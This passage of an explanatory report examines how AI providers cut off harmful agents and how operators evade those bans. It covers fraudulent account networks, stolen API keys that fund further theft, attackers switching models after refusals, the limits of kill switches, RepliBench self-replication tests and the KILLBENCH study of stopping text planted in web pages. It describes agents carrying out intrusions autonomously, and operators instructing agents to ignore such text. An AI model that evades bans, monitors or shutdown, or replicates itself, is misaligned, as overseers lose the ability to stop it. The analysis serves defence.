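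In the end, OpenAI didn't cut Cursor off. It extended the November deadline, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI's models would stay in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and developers would also get Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) adds that the deal strengthens protections around how customers can use OpenAI's models and their outputs.

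SpaceX had months of notice, lawyers and something to offer in return, while Belo had only an email and a form. Some of that difference is justified, because giving notice is safe in a contract dispute but may be dangerous when the provider suspects an attack. But the OpenClaw users were also in a dispute over terms, and they got no notice. The companies haven't disclosed the financial terms of the Cursor deal, and they haven't explained in their announcements how the new protections work, so outsiders can't tell whether the threat of a cut-off won OpenAI better safeguards or a better price.

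## How cut-off users regain access, and what providers do about it

After a provider closes an operator's account, the operator can open a new account, use a stolen key, buy access through a reseller or move to another company's model. Because the harness keeps the task's history, the operator can then restart the agent roughly where it stopped.

| Route back | What the first provider sees | Who loses access if it cuts the agent off again |
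|---|---|---|
| New account | An unfamiliar customer | The operator |
| Stolen key | An existing customer, perhaps busier than usual | The thief and the key's owner |
| Reseller | Accounts that mix many people's requests | Everyone whose requests go through those accounts |
| Another provider | Nothing | Nobody |

### Networks of replacement accounts

The best figures on replacement accounts come from investigations of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and in its September 2026 threat report it accuses several Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's outputs through networks of fraudulent accounts. The last column below is calculated from the report's figures.

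| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Requests | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | The busiest day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | Ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Ten days | About 6 |

A detector that looks for heavy use by a single account would miss Moonshot's network, because six requests a day is fewer than many people send a chatbot in one sitting. Alibaba's accounts were much busier, at 860 requests a day, but one coding agent can easily send that many.

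When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the same proxy services supply several companies. Anthropic competes with all of these companies, and outsiders can't check its claims. Its counts of accounts are probably more reliable than its conclusions about who was behind them, because it can count accounts directly.

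A criminal's agent needs only one working account, while a distiller needs many at once because it wants millions of answers. If a provider banned one account a day, an operator with 5,000 spares could keep going for more than 13 years, so the provider has to find all of the operator's accounts. Anthropic found a smaller-scale version of this problem in a network of fake dating apps, which used many throwaway organisations as well as accounts held by the operator's employees.

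### Buying access from a reseller

An authorised reseller can identify a harmful customer and cut them off when the provider asks, but a fraudulent reseller has strong reasons not to. Anthropic describes criminal networks that bring in new stolen keys and login sessions as the old ones run out, so a customer may not notice when the provider revokes one.

Buyers take a risk too. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. A banned user could therefore regain access through an account stolen from one of these customers.

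A banned user might regain access without trying. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. The requests in Moonshot's row of the table came from these customers. Someone banned by Anthropic who switched to Kimi, Moonshot's model, might have kept using Claude, and Anthropic would have seen only Moonshot's disguised accounts.

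### Moving to another provider

Attackers often use several companies' models anyway. The security company Straiker describes a campaign that used Claude, Grok and Kimi against banks. Business Today reports that the attackers allegedly posed as an authorised testing team and switched to ready-made attack code when a model refused to help.

Straiker counted more than 400 targeted financial organisations but has not shown that the attackers broke into all of them. Nobody has independently verified its findings across the alleged targets. Anthropic reportedly revoked the compromised credential the attackers were using, and xAI, which makes Grok, began an investigation. Even if both companies shut the attackers out completely, neither could stop them from using Kimi.

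Differences in safeguards can influence which model a user moves to. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities because the model's safeguards got in the way. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, where they judged the safeguards weaker.

Some attackers avoid American providers from the start. *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes an FBI alert about Artex, an open-source program that can run hacking agents on many companies' models. In the installations investigators examined, attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI says attackers chose these models because they were capable and fairly cheap, and had no observable guardrails when the attacker described the work as security testing.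 An attacker can also run an open-weight model without a provider.

Still, a ban matters to an attacker who wants the strongest model. GTG-50020, a financially motivated attacker that targeted about thirty AI companies, tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all of them failed.

### Why a stolen key is the hardest route to close

According to Anthropic, a thief can resell a stolen key, use it to run an agent at someone else's expense, or hide behind the owner's name. The last use creates most of the difficulty for the provider, which has to separate the thief's requests from the owner's on the same account. If it revokes the key, it stops the owner's software as well as the thief's.

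The theft from METR, which evaluates AI models, shows how well a thief can blend in. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine. A fault in the researcher's app silently switched off the login check, and an attacker got one of the agents to reveal its API key. METR (2026) reports that the attacker used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks, or nearly $29,000 a day.

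METR didn't notice sooner because its own evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and produce many error messages about usage limits, which staff had learned to ignore. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill for staff to notice, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key. Staff eventually realised that the increase in usage didn't come from any evaluation, revoked the researcher's access and alerted the developer.

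METR doesn't say what the thief used the models for, so this may have been resale rather than an attack on anyone else. But a provider would have had the same trouble recognising a harmful agent in METR's traffic, especially because safety evaluations can deliberately include dangerous tasks.

GTG-50029, the political hacker mentioned earlier, caused harm. Anthropic describes a single French speaker who targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026, and who worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacker tracked 42 targets and got into the internal systems of at least 14. A break-in at a platform for managing political campaigns yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

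GTG-50029 rotated among keys, which made each owner's extra usage smaller. With ten keys, for example, each owner would see only a tenth of the hacker's requests, and the hacker would still have nine keys if a provider revoked one.

GTG-50020 stole an AI vendor's production keys for several providers by planting malicious instructions in a system the vendor used for automated evaluations. The attacker's software automatically switched to those keys and continued attacking the vendor and other targets. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, GTG-50014, also switched to victims' keys.

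Thieves put stolen keys to use quickly. In one campaign, ai.rud.is (2026) found that the thieves' software tested a key's value within seconds of taking it. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* relays Unit 42's finding that criminals feed stolen keys into unauthorised resale services within minutes. One victim incurred nearly $1 million in charges before containing the theft.

### Stolen keys that pay for more theft

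In autumn 2026, attackers turned stealing API keys into a business that partly financed itself. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that the company's decoy servers captured requests from Artex agents between 3 October and 5 November. In the main campaign, the agents searched for exposed AI applications, took the API keys stored in them, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to pay for the model calls they needed to find more.

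Amazon learned about this because some of its decoys imitated services that pass requests on to language models, and the agents sent those decoys requests containing their own working memory.

These records listed hundreds of targets but don't prove that the agents broke into them. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026) notes that Amazon couldn't independently verify every outcome the agents recorded.

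Amazon has moderate confidence that the activity came from several separate groups linked to China, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Amazon's evidence includes prompts in simplified Chinese, computers set to Chinese time and instructions to avoid targets in mainland China. Cybernews also says Amazon disrupted the campaign on 5 November. Moses gives that date only as the end of the period in which the decoys captured requests, so the attackers may have continued afterwards.

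A campaign like this can sustain itself only if agents using the average stolen key find at least one replacement before someone revokes that key. Suppose a stolen key lasts five days and the agents using it find a new one every four days. Each key then yields 1.25 replacements, and the pool of stolen keys grows. If providers and owners cut the average life of a stolen key to three days, each yields only 0.75, and the pool shrinks. Faster revocation could therefore end the campaign even if providers never found every stolen key, unless the attackers paid for model calls in some other way.

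### The OpenCode breach

OpenCode is a widely used program for coding with AI agents. Its Console service stores a team's API keys in one place, so team members can use the models without seeing the keys. On the night of 16 October 2026, intruders entered an old Console system that OpenCode was retiring. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users and that OpenCode notified all three providers.

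Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised, according to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI said it worked with OpenCode to restore customers' access and return the credits that the attackers had used. Blocking a key limits the damage but leaves the owner without service until they replace it. Returning credits helps the owner but doesn't stop the thief. The report doesn't say whether OpenAI also blocked keys, or whether Anthropic and Google gave refunds.

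Some users reported unauthorised charges of more than $1,000. OpenCode blamed a large distillation operation, but experts questioned this because nobody had shown what the thieves did with the keys. During OpenCode's investigation, safeguards in the models it was using began blocking the analysis of malicious code, much as they had for Hugging Face in July, until OpenCode joined an OpenAI programme for verified defenders.

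### Identity checks

Anthropic can require a customer to verify their identity if it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. This makes banned accounts harder to replace. If Anthropic checked every account, a network the size of Moonshot's would need 5,380 identities that passed, but a lone attacker would need only one, which they might borrow or buy.

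Criminals have found ways around identity checks on other services. GTG-50020 automated parts of the process to build a stock of verified accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces. It also lured people to lookalike verification sites and captured their verified sessions after they completed a genuine check. In a separate Artex campaign, attackers used live deepfake video to try to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. These cases don't show how well an AI provider's checks work, and Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts its own checks have stopped.

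Identity checks don't stop someone from using a stolen key, because its owner may be a verified customer. They also require honest people to submit documents that a later breach could expose. Some people don't have an accepted document, and an engineer might trigger a check just by working during a business trip to Shanghai. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers this trouble, but it lets a replacement account operate until it looks suspicious.

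Providers can also give new accounts less freedom. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the messages that precede the model's reasoning, because distillers used such changes to extract that reasoning. The restriction makes a new account less useful to a distiller, but it could also inconvenience honest new users whose harnesses edit the message history.

### Linking accounts to one another

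To ban a whole pool of accounts, a provider has to find something they share, such as a payment card or device. If a banned user opens a new account with the same card, the provider can refuse it before the agent makes any requests. Anthropic says it uses metadata to find accounts connected to proxy networks, then tries to attribute them to one organisation so that it can act against the whole organisation. It doesn't say which metadata.

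Operators know about these links and try to break them. Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections that disguised where the requests came from. Its quick move to a second pool suggests Anthropic hadn't linked the two, or hadn't done so in time.

The work itself can be harder to disguise. Alibaba's system inserted a fixed instruction into every request, and identical wording across thousands of supposedly unrelated accounts is strong evidence that they belong together. Operators could vary the wording, but they would still want the same kind of answer. After removing a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, Anthropic built automated detectors based on the operation's behaviour. These could help it recognise the same people under a new name. However, comparing accounts this way means analysing their content,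 which is harder under zero data retention.

A provider that links accounts wrongly punishes people for someone else's conduct. Students share university networks, colleagues share office computers, and a freelancer may pay for several clients' accounts with one card. If the provider bans every account linked to that card, all the clients could lose access because of one client's faulty agent. A shared card or network is a good reason to look more closely at an account, but a provider needs further evidence before closing it.

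### Revoking leaked keys automatically

Automatic revocation works best when a developer accidentally publishes a key, because the provider can disable it without waiting for the developer to reply. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025) reports that the security company Wiz examined 50 AI companies and found that 65% had leaked verified secrets on GitHub. Wiz tried to warn the affected companies, but half of its warnings got no response or didn't get through.

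A 2024 experiment shows the risk of warning the owner and leaving the key active. Researchers at the security company Permiso deliberately published an AWS key that gave access to language models, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. AWS warned them the same day, but attackers started trying the key within minutes. AWS restricted the key 37 days after the leak, but this apparently didn't stop the attackers, who sent more than 75,000 prompts over two days about 40 days after the leak. AWS objected that the researchers had ignored its security advice on purpose. Its response may have changed since then.

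Revoking a leaked key, even quickly, doesn't fix whatever leaked it. One AWS customer replaced a key after a warning, then got a second warning a few weeks later because the same app was leaking the replacement.

Scanning public code would not have caught METR's key, which came from a running app, or OpenCode's, which came from a company's internal system. Thieves also take keys from employees' computers. JetStream Security's *LLM Keys Are Being Targeted. Are You Protected?* (2026) describes a program built for this. On 7 May 2026, only 3 of 93 antivirus vendors flagged it as suspicious.

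Automatic revocation causes an outage at a time the owner didn't choose. OpenCode users were advised to create a replacement key first, move their software to it and only then revoke the old one. That avoids an outage, but the thief can keep using the old key in the meantime. Immediate revocation is usually better for a key that anyone on the internet can read, since most businesses can recover more easily from an hour's interruption than from a day of unlimited theft.

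### Short-lived and restricted keys

A key that expires within an hour is of little value to a criminal who plans to sell it next week. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. It examined login tokens stolen from 5,871 infected computers. These tokens keep a person signed in to a website. When a criminal channel released them on 2 August 2026, 164 of the 561 Anthropic tokens (29%) had not expired, compared with 9,213 of Google's 9,829 (94%).

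The gap suggests that how long a login lasts greatly affects how many stolen tokens are still usable. But these tokens are not API keys, and Okta counted expiry dates without confirming that each token still worked. The thieves may also have collected some companies' tokens earlier than others.

An owner can limit how a stolen key is used even before it expires by allowing it to work only from the company's own servers or only for one project. In one Artex incident that the internet company Cloudflare investigated, attackers obtained a token for a customer's whole account, with no limits on where or how often it could be used. They made about 400 requests for copies of databases in an hour, although Cloudflare didn't confirm that any succeeded. A token restricted to the customer's own machines would have been much less useful elsewhere.

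Neither measure works well while the thief still has access to the victim's computer. Anthropic describes malware that waits for the victim to log in again after a reset, then steals the new session too. The attacker in the METR case also added a way to get back into the researcher's machine, so changing the key alone would not have been enough.

Large companies can automate the renewal of short-lived keys, but a small team has to set that up and maintain it. A fault in the renewal service stops every agent that depends on it. Limiting a key to known network addresses also causes outages when staff work from home or the company moves to a new cloud service.

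### Spending caps

A spending cap limits the loss from a stolen API key even if nobody notices the theft. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose monthly bill rose about 455-fold after two days of unauthorised use. They say Google declined to reduce the bill. An enforced cap of $500 would have more than covered their normal work and prevented almost all of the loss.

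Choosing a spending cap is harder for a customer whose spending varies. A thief spending at the average rate in the METR case would reach $10,000 in about eight hours, but a large evaluation might legitimately spend that much too. With a $10,000 cap, METR would have had to keep raising the limit or risk losing an evaluation halfway through. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. These don't interrupt evaluations, but they only work if somebody reads them.

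The provider also has to enforce the cap quickly. IBM's *LLMjacking* says some thieves have run up bills beyond the victim's usage limit. If a provider adds up spending only every few hours, for example, a fast agent can far exceed the cap before the provider stops it.

With a cap in place, a thief who uses up a company's monthly allowance in one night can also shut down its customer service agent for the rest of the month. Separate keys and caps for each project reduce this risk. Seemant Sehgal, founder of the security company BreachLock, recommended both after the OpenCode breach (Global Security Mag, 2026).

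However, spending is a poor measure of harm. An agent that uses $20 of computing to break into a hospital's network will not trigger a spending cap meant to catch a $20,000 theft.

### Sharing warnings between providers

A provider that bans an operator could warn whichever companies the operator is likely to try next. Anthropic says it shares information about attackers with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. In the dating-app case, it sent its findings to other AI companies whose models had done parts of the work, and gave Apple and Google details relevant to their app stores. Anthropic doesn't report what the recipients did, so there is no evidence of how often a warning stopped someone from moving to another provider.

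The risk to privacy depends on what the provider shares. A web address used by malware reveals little about ordinary customers, and Anthropic publishes many such addresses. A name or card number identifies a person who may be innocent. Sharing transcripts would be worse, because they can contain information about a company's customers, who never agreed to let a second AI provider see it.

A shared blacklist would also spread mistakes. An honest business that one provider bans by mistake can usually move to another, but the blacklist could prevent that. If the first provider later reversed its ban, every company that received the warning would need to learn of the reversal and restore the customer's access. The customer would also need to know that the warning existed, which providers might not want to reveal to a real attacker.

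Competition is a further concern because these companies are rivals. If they agree not to serve someone, the agreement may look like a boycott, which competition law restricts in many countries. Detailed warnings could also reveal who a rival's customers are and how much they buy. In OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, for example, concern about broken terms was hard to separate from rivalry with Cursor's new owner. If a complaint like this automatically led other providers to cut off the customer, any provider could use one to damage a competitor.

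Providers can reduce these risks by sharing technical evidence first, identifying people only in serious cases, and letting each company decide for itself. This is slower than a shared blacklist, and an attacker can use the delay. But if a customer was wrongly accused, the next provider may look at the evidence and disagree.

Sharing information also works only among providers that want to stop the same people. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu of running or using networks of fraudulent accounts, so it is unlikely to tell them how it detects such accounts. Yet the FBI found DeepSeek's models more often than any others in attackers' Artex installations. By warning each other, American companies could keep a banned operator away from their strongest models, but they would not stop one who is satisfied with DeepSeek's.

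## Agents a provider cannot switch off, and who else can stop them

A model's developer can cut off an agent only if the agent's requests reach servers the developer controls. In the three situations below they don't, so someone else has to stop the agent.

| Where the model runs | Who can refuse the agent's requests | What the model's developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the operator's own machines | Only the operator | Nothing to that copy |
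| Open-weight model rented from a hosting company | The hosting company | Alert the hosting company |
| Closed model installed in a customer's isolated network | The customer, or the contractor that runs the system | Withhold new versions and enforce the contract |

### Open-weight models, downloaded or rented

An operator who downloads an open-weight model is limited mainly by memory. Models are commonly compressed to four bits per parameter. At that size, the 20-billion-parameter model that PromptLock uses needs about 10 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. A trillion-parameter model needs about 500 gigabytes, which takes at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. So a lone criminal can own the hardware for a small model but will probably have to rent it for the largest ones.

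A downloaded model may still refuse harmful requests, because the effects of its training are in the file. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful tasks, worded with known jailbreaks. Agents using OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 carried 38% of the tasks through to the end, compared with 93% for xAI's closed Grok 4.3 and 99.5% for Google's open-weight Gemma 4. An "uncensored" version of Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download, never refused a task of its own accord. These figures count every run that the agent didn't abandon, including any that did no harm.

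Grok's result shows that a closed model doesn't necessarily refuse more than an open one. The advantage of a closed model is that its developer can watch how people use it and cut them off when the training fails.

An operator can rent an open-weight model in two ways. The first is through the API of a hosting company such as Fireworks AI, which can terminate accounts as Anthropic does. Its bans are easier to get round than Anthropic's, because a banned operator can point the harness at another of the many companies that can serve the same model. The host may also find it harder to detect misuse. The Anthropic classifiers that need the least compute use a model's internal numbers, and a host that offered fifty models would have to train a separate classifier for each.

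Alternatively, the operator can rent a bare server with suitable chips and install the model on it. The host knows who is paying and how hard the machine is working, but doesn't normally read the prompts. *Beyond Training* describes a proposal to make cloud companies check the identity of customers who use their computers for advanced AI development, much as banks check theirs. These checks are easier to apply to training, where a few identifiable customers commit to very long jobs, than to everyday use, where programs send huge numbers of small requests.

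### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

In 2026, two US courts considered a dispute that was partly about whether Anthropic could switch off Claude after delivering it. Since March 2025, the Department of Defense (which the government now calls the Department of War) had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In early March 2026, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered the removal of its products.

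In its first court filing, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government warned that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or alter Claude's behaviour before or during a wartime operation.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave two reasons for suspicion. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic had wanted the department to call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two bans. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive had told the department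 that the company did not object to that use.

Anthropic replied that it had no such switch. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports an April filing in which the company said it could not control Claude, or see how the Pentagon used it, after deployment.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the technical details, which the government did not rebut. Anthropic hands the model to the department or a contractor and afterwards can't access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. The installed model stays the same until it is replaced by a newly trained one, which cloud companies and the department test before anyone uses it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The two bans were therefore only promises in a contract, and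 Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and no direct way to notice a breach.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from future updates. The government later told the court that it feared Anthropic would deliver a poisoned new version, and that real-time access was not its "true concern". On 27 August the judge ruled the designation unlawful, partly because the government had given no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

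The department had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, which defines supply chain risk more broadly. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks amounts to manipulating the product, whatever the motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that this reasoning applies even if Anthropic can't reach the model after delivery. The department will want newer versions, and Anthropic trains each of them. The dissenting judge would have limited the law to subversive or deceptive acts.

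Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

Neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to switch off a copy it has delivered. If an agent built on Claude Gov went wrong inside a classified network, the department and its contractors would have to stop it. Anthropic could withhold the next version, but the installed one would keep working.

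The appeals ruling could also discourage providers from keeping more control over what they sell to the military. The National Law Review article warns that, on the majority's reading, the government could designate an online software company as a risk merely because the company can cut off customers who don't pay. The government might likewise designate a provider as a risk because it can terminate a harmful agent.

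### What an operator loses by leaving closed models

An operator who can't use closed models has to use open-weight ones, which are somewhat less capable. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on hacking tasks at four to seven months.

The institute estimates that leading open-weight models in July 2026 were roughly as good at hacking as closed models from between December 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 ran its espionage campaign before then, in September 2025, so by summer 2026 anyone with enough hardware could probably run a model at least as good at hacking as the one GTG-1002 used.

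So even a perfect ban would delay an attacker's access to a particular ability by only a few months. The delay is still useful because defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable models.

The gap is probably wider for attackers with little money. The strongest open-weight models probably need data-centre chips, so a criminal with one gaming computer has to use a smaller, weaker model.

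Attackers still go to considerable trouble to use hosted models. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and the Artex agents stole API keys so that they could make model calls at someone else's expense. If they had downloaded a model instead, they would have needed chips to run it on.

This evidence is biased towards hosted models. Anthropic can report only on people who use Claude, and Amazon's decoys caught agents that were looking for API keys, which are useful only with hosted models. Attackers who run their own models are much harder to count. Attackers may also prefer hosted models partly because banned users can get back in, and if providers became much better at keeping them out, more attackers would presumably settle for running a model that was a few months behind.

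### Whether an agent could run its own copy

In all these cases, a person chooses the model and sets it up. An agent that could do this itself would be harder to stop, because it would need neither a provider nor an operator. It would have to get money or stolen access, find a machine with enough memory, download an open-weight model and copy its own harness onto the machine. It would then have to keep running after the machine's owner noticed.

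*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, breaks the problem down similarly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of nine groups. The models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up agents that would last. The researchers concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

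One success in ten attempts is also a lenient standard. An agent with a 7% chance of success per attempt has about a 52% chance of meeting it, if the attempts are independent. Failures have no consequences in a test, but a real cloud company might close the account after the second rejected identity document.

These tests can also underestimate the danger, because they often use simulated services and stop after a fixed time. A real agent might have weeks, thousands of badly secured machines to choose from, and a human accomplice to pass the identity check.

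Agents have taken some of these steps in real incidents. In the July intrusion, agents took over Hugging Face servers and shared stolen credentials, but their models kept running on OpenAI's machines, where OpenAI could stop them. The Artex agents stole keys that paid for further model calls, but each key still depended on a provider. As far as is publicly known, neither group of agents installed its own model. An ordinary web server usually lacks the chips to run a large model at a useful speed.

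### Other parties that can stop an agent

Even an agent that runs its own model needs a machine, and usually some accounts and money. This gives several other parties a chance to stop it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | How an agent may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything the harness records | The harness and all its tools | The operator may not notice, or may want the harm |
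| Cloud host | The customer, payments, network traffic and machine load | The server and everything on it | Another host, or a hacked machine |
| Identity system | Which credentials it issued to which agent | New credentials, and existing ones if someone revokes them | Credentials from elsewhere |
| Attacked service | Logins, network addresses and actions on its own systems | Access to its own data and accounts | New accounts, or another target |
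| Payment company | Who pays whom, and how much | Payments for servers or model access, and a scam's income | Stolen cards or cryptocurrency |
| Issuer of chip licences (proposed) | Depends on the design | All work on a licensed chip | Older or unlicensed chips |

**The operator** has the most complete control over a faulty agent because it can shut down the harness, but it has to notice the fault first. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run.

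**The cloud host** can act on a network address from a victim's logs, whereas a model provider can do little with one. If the address leads to one of its servers, the host can shut that server down without knowing which model the agent uses. If the harness runs there, the shutdown stops both the harness and any scripts the agent has left on the machine. But the server may belong to an innocent business that the attacker has hacked, and shutting it down would interrupt that business too.

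**Identity systems** issue the tokens that an agent uses to open email, databases and other services. Okta, which sells such a system, describes its kill switch for agents as a manual procedure in which an administrator must disable the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. Okta plans to add automatic triggers but hasn't released them. For now, it advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own alerts and written instructions for staff.

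MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells a more flexible version. According to Axios, its Agent Kill Switch can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But the product can presumably block only the credentials it controls, so a password the agent found in an old email might still work.

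**The attacked service** can close the accounts an agent uses and replace any credentials it has stolen, as Hugging Face did. It doesn't need to know who runs the agent or where the model is running. But this protects only its own systems, and the agent can move on to another target.

**Payment companies** can see that a customer is renting servers but not what the servers are doing. They are more useful against fraud. If a bank freezes the account that a scammer's victims pay into, the scam stops making money, no matter which model wrote the messages.

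**Chip controls** could affect even a model running on the operator's own machines. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. The licence issuer could then presumably stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. Versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the most advanced chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that every such chip had the mechanism.

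Chip controls are also indiscriminate, because a chip without a licence can't do legitimate work either. They would do little about smaller models, which can run on a gaming computer, and would be hard to use against a government that makes or modifies its own chips. *Beyond Training* likewise finds none of its 20 measures adequate against a highly capable state running models itself.

### Websites that ask an agent to stop

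An agent reads the pages it visits, so the owner of an attacked website can also try to stop it by posting a message that leads the model to abandon its task. Visitors to MJ Rathbun's pages tried something similar when they posted a string that makes Claude refuse to respond.

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test the idea. Its 550 harmful tasks fall into eight categories, which include harassment, collecting personal data and searching websites for weaknesses. The agents worked on practice websites, and the researchers placed the stopping text on the second page that each agent visited. They compared four kinds of text:

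- **A direct command** to stop, written like the hidden instructions that attackers use to hijack agents.
- **A legal warning** that cites computer misuse laws in the US, the UK and the EU.
- **An optimised string** of tokens, which an algorithm had tuned on a small model to make it refuse.
- **AutoGuard**, a text that the researchers developed by trial and error. One model proposed wordings, an agent attempted harmful tasks on pages that contained them, and another model scored the results. An algorithm then chose the wording that worked best across several models and all ten types of jailbreak.

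The main measure is the share of agents that stopped as soon as they encountered the text, before doing anything harmful. It excludes tasks the agent had already refused. If an agent refused 40 of 100 tasks on its own and the text stopped another 30, the text would score 50%, because it stopped 30 of the remaining 60.

| Text on the page | Harmful tasks stopped, average across agents | Honest tasks that a GPT-5.2 agent completed |
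|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

AutoGuard worked much better against some agents than others. It stopped 98% of harmful tasks for an agent that used Grok 4.3 and could read images. Across all four kinds of text, the rate averaged 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma 4.

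A malicious operator can reduce these rates by warning the agent in advance. When the agent's instructions included a warning to ignore any such text, AutoGuard's average fell to 16% and the direct command's to 8%. Agents with this warning are the most relevant to a website facing a deliberate attack, because an operator can add it with almost no effort.

Removing a model's refusals had a less predictable effect. The legal warning stopped the uncensored Qwen agent in only 0.16% of tasks, but AutoGuard stopped it in 39%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the retraining stopped the model from refusing users' harmful requests but left its tendency to follow text that looks like a developer's instructions.

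The damage to honest agents is a more serious obstacle. If 1,000 agents visited a website and ten were malicious, AutoGuard would stop about five of the ten at the rates for GPT-5.2. The 990 honest agents would complete about 218 tasks instead of 779. A shop that wants agents to buy things couldn't accept this on every page. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only where harm is concentrated, such as account settings, payment pages and tools for exporting data in bulk.

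Results would probably be worse in real use. Every agent in the benchmark that reached the second page received the text, but a real agent might never open the right page, or its harness might remove hidden text before the model sees it. The tests covered only web-browsing agents, with one run per combination, and used a single model for the honest tasks. They measured whether agents stopped, but not how much harm the text prevented.

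The method may become less effective as models improve. Developers are trying to make agents ignore instructions planted in web pages, and an agent that ignored all of them would also ignore a website's request to stop. Lee and colleagues see the text as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for giving agents rules they must follow.

### Revoking the agent's other credentials

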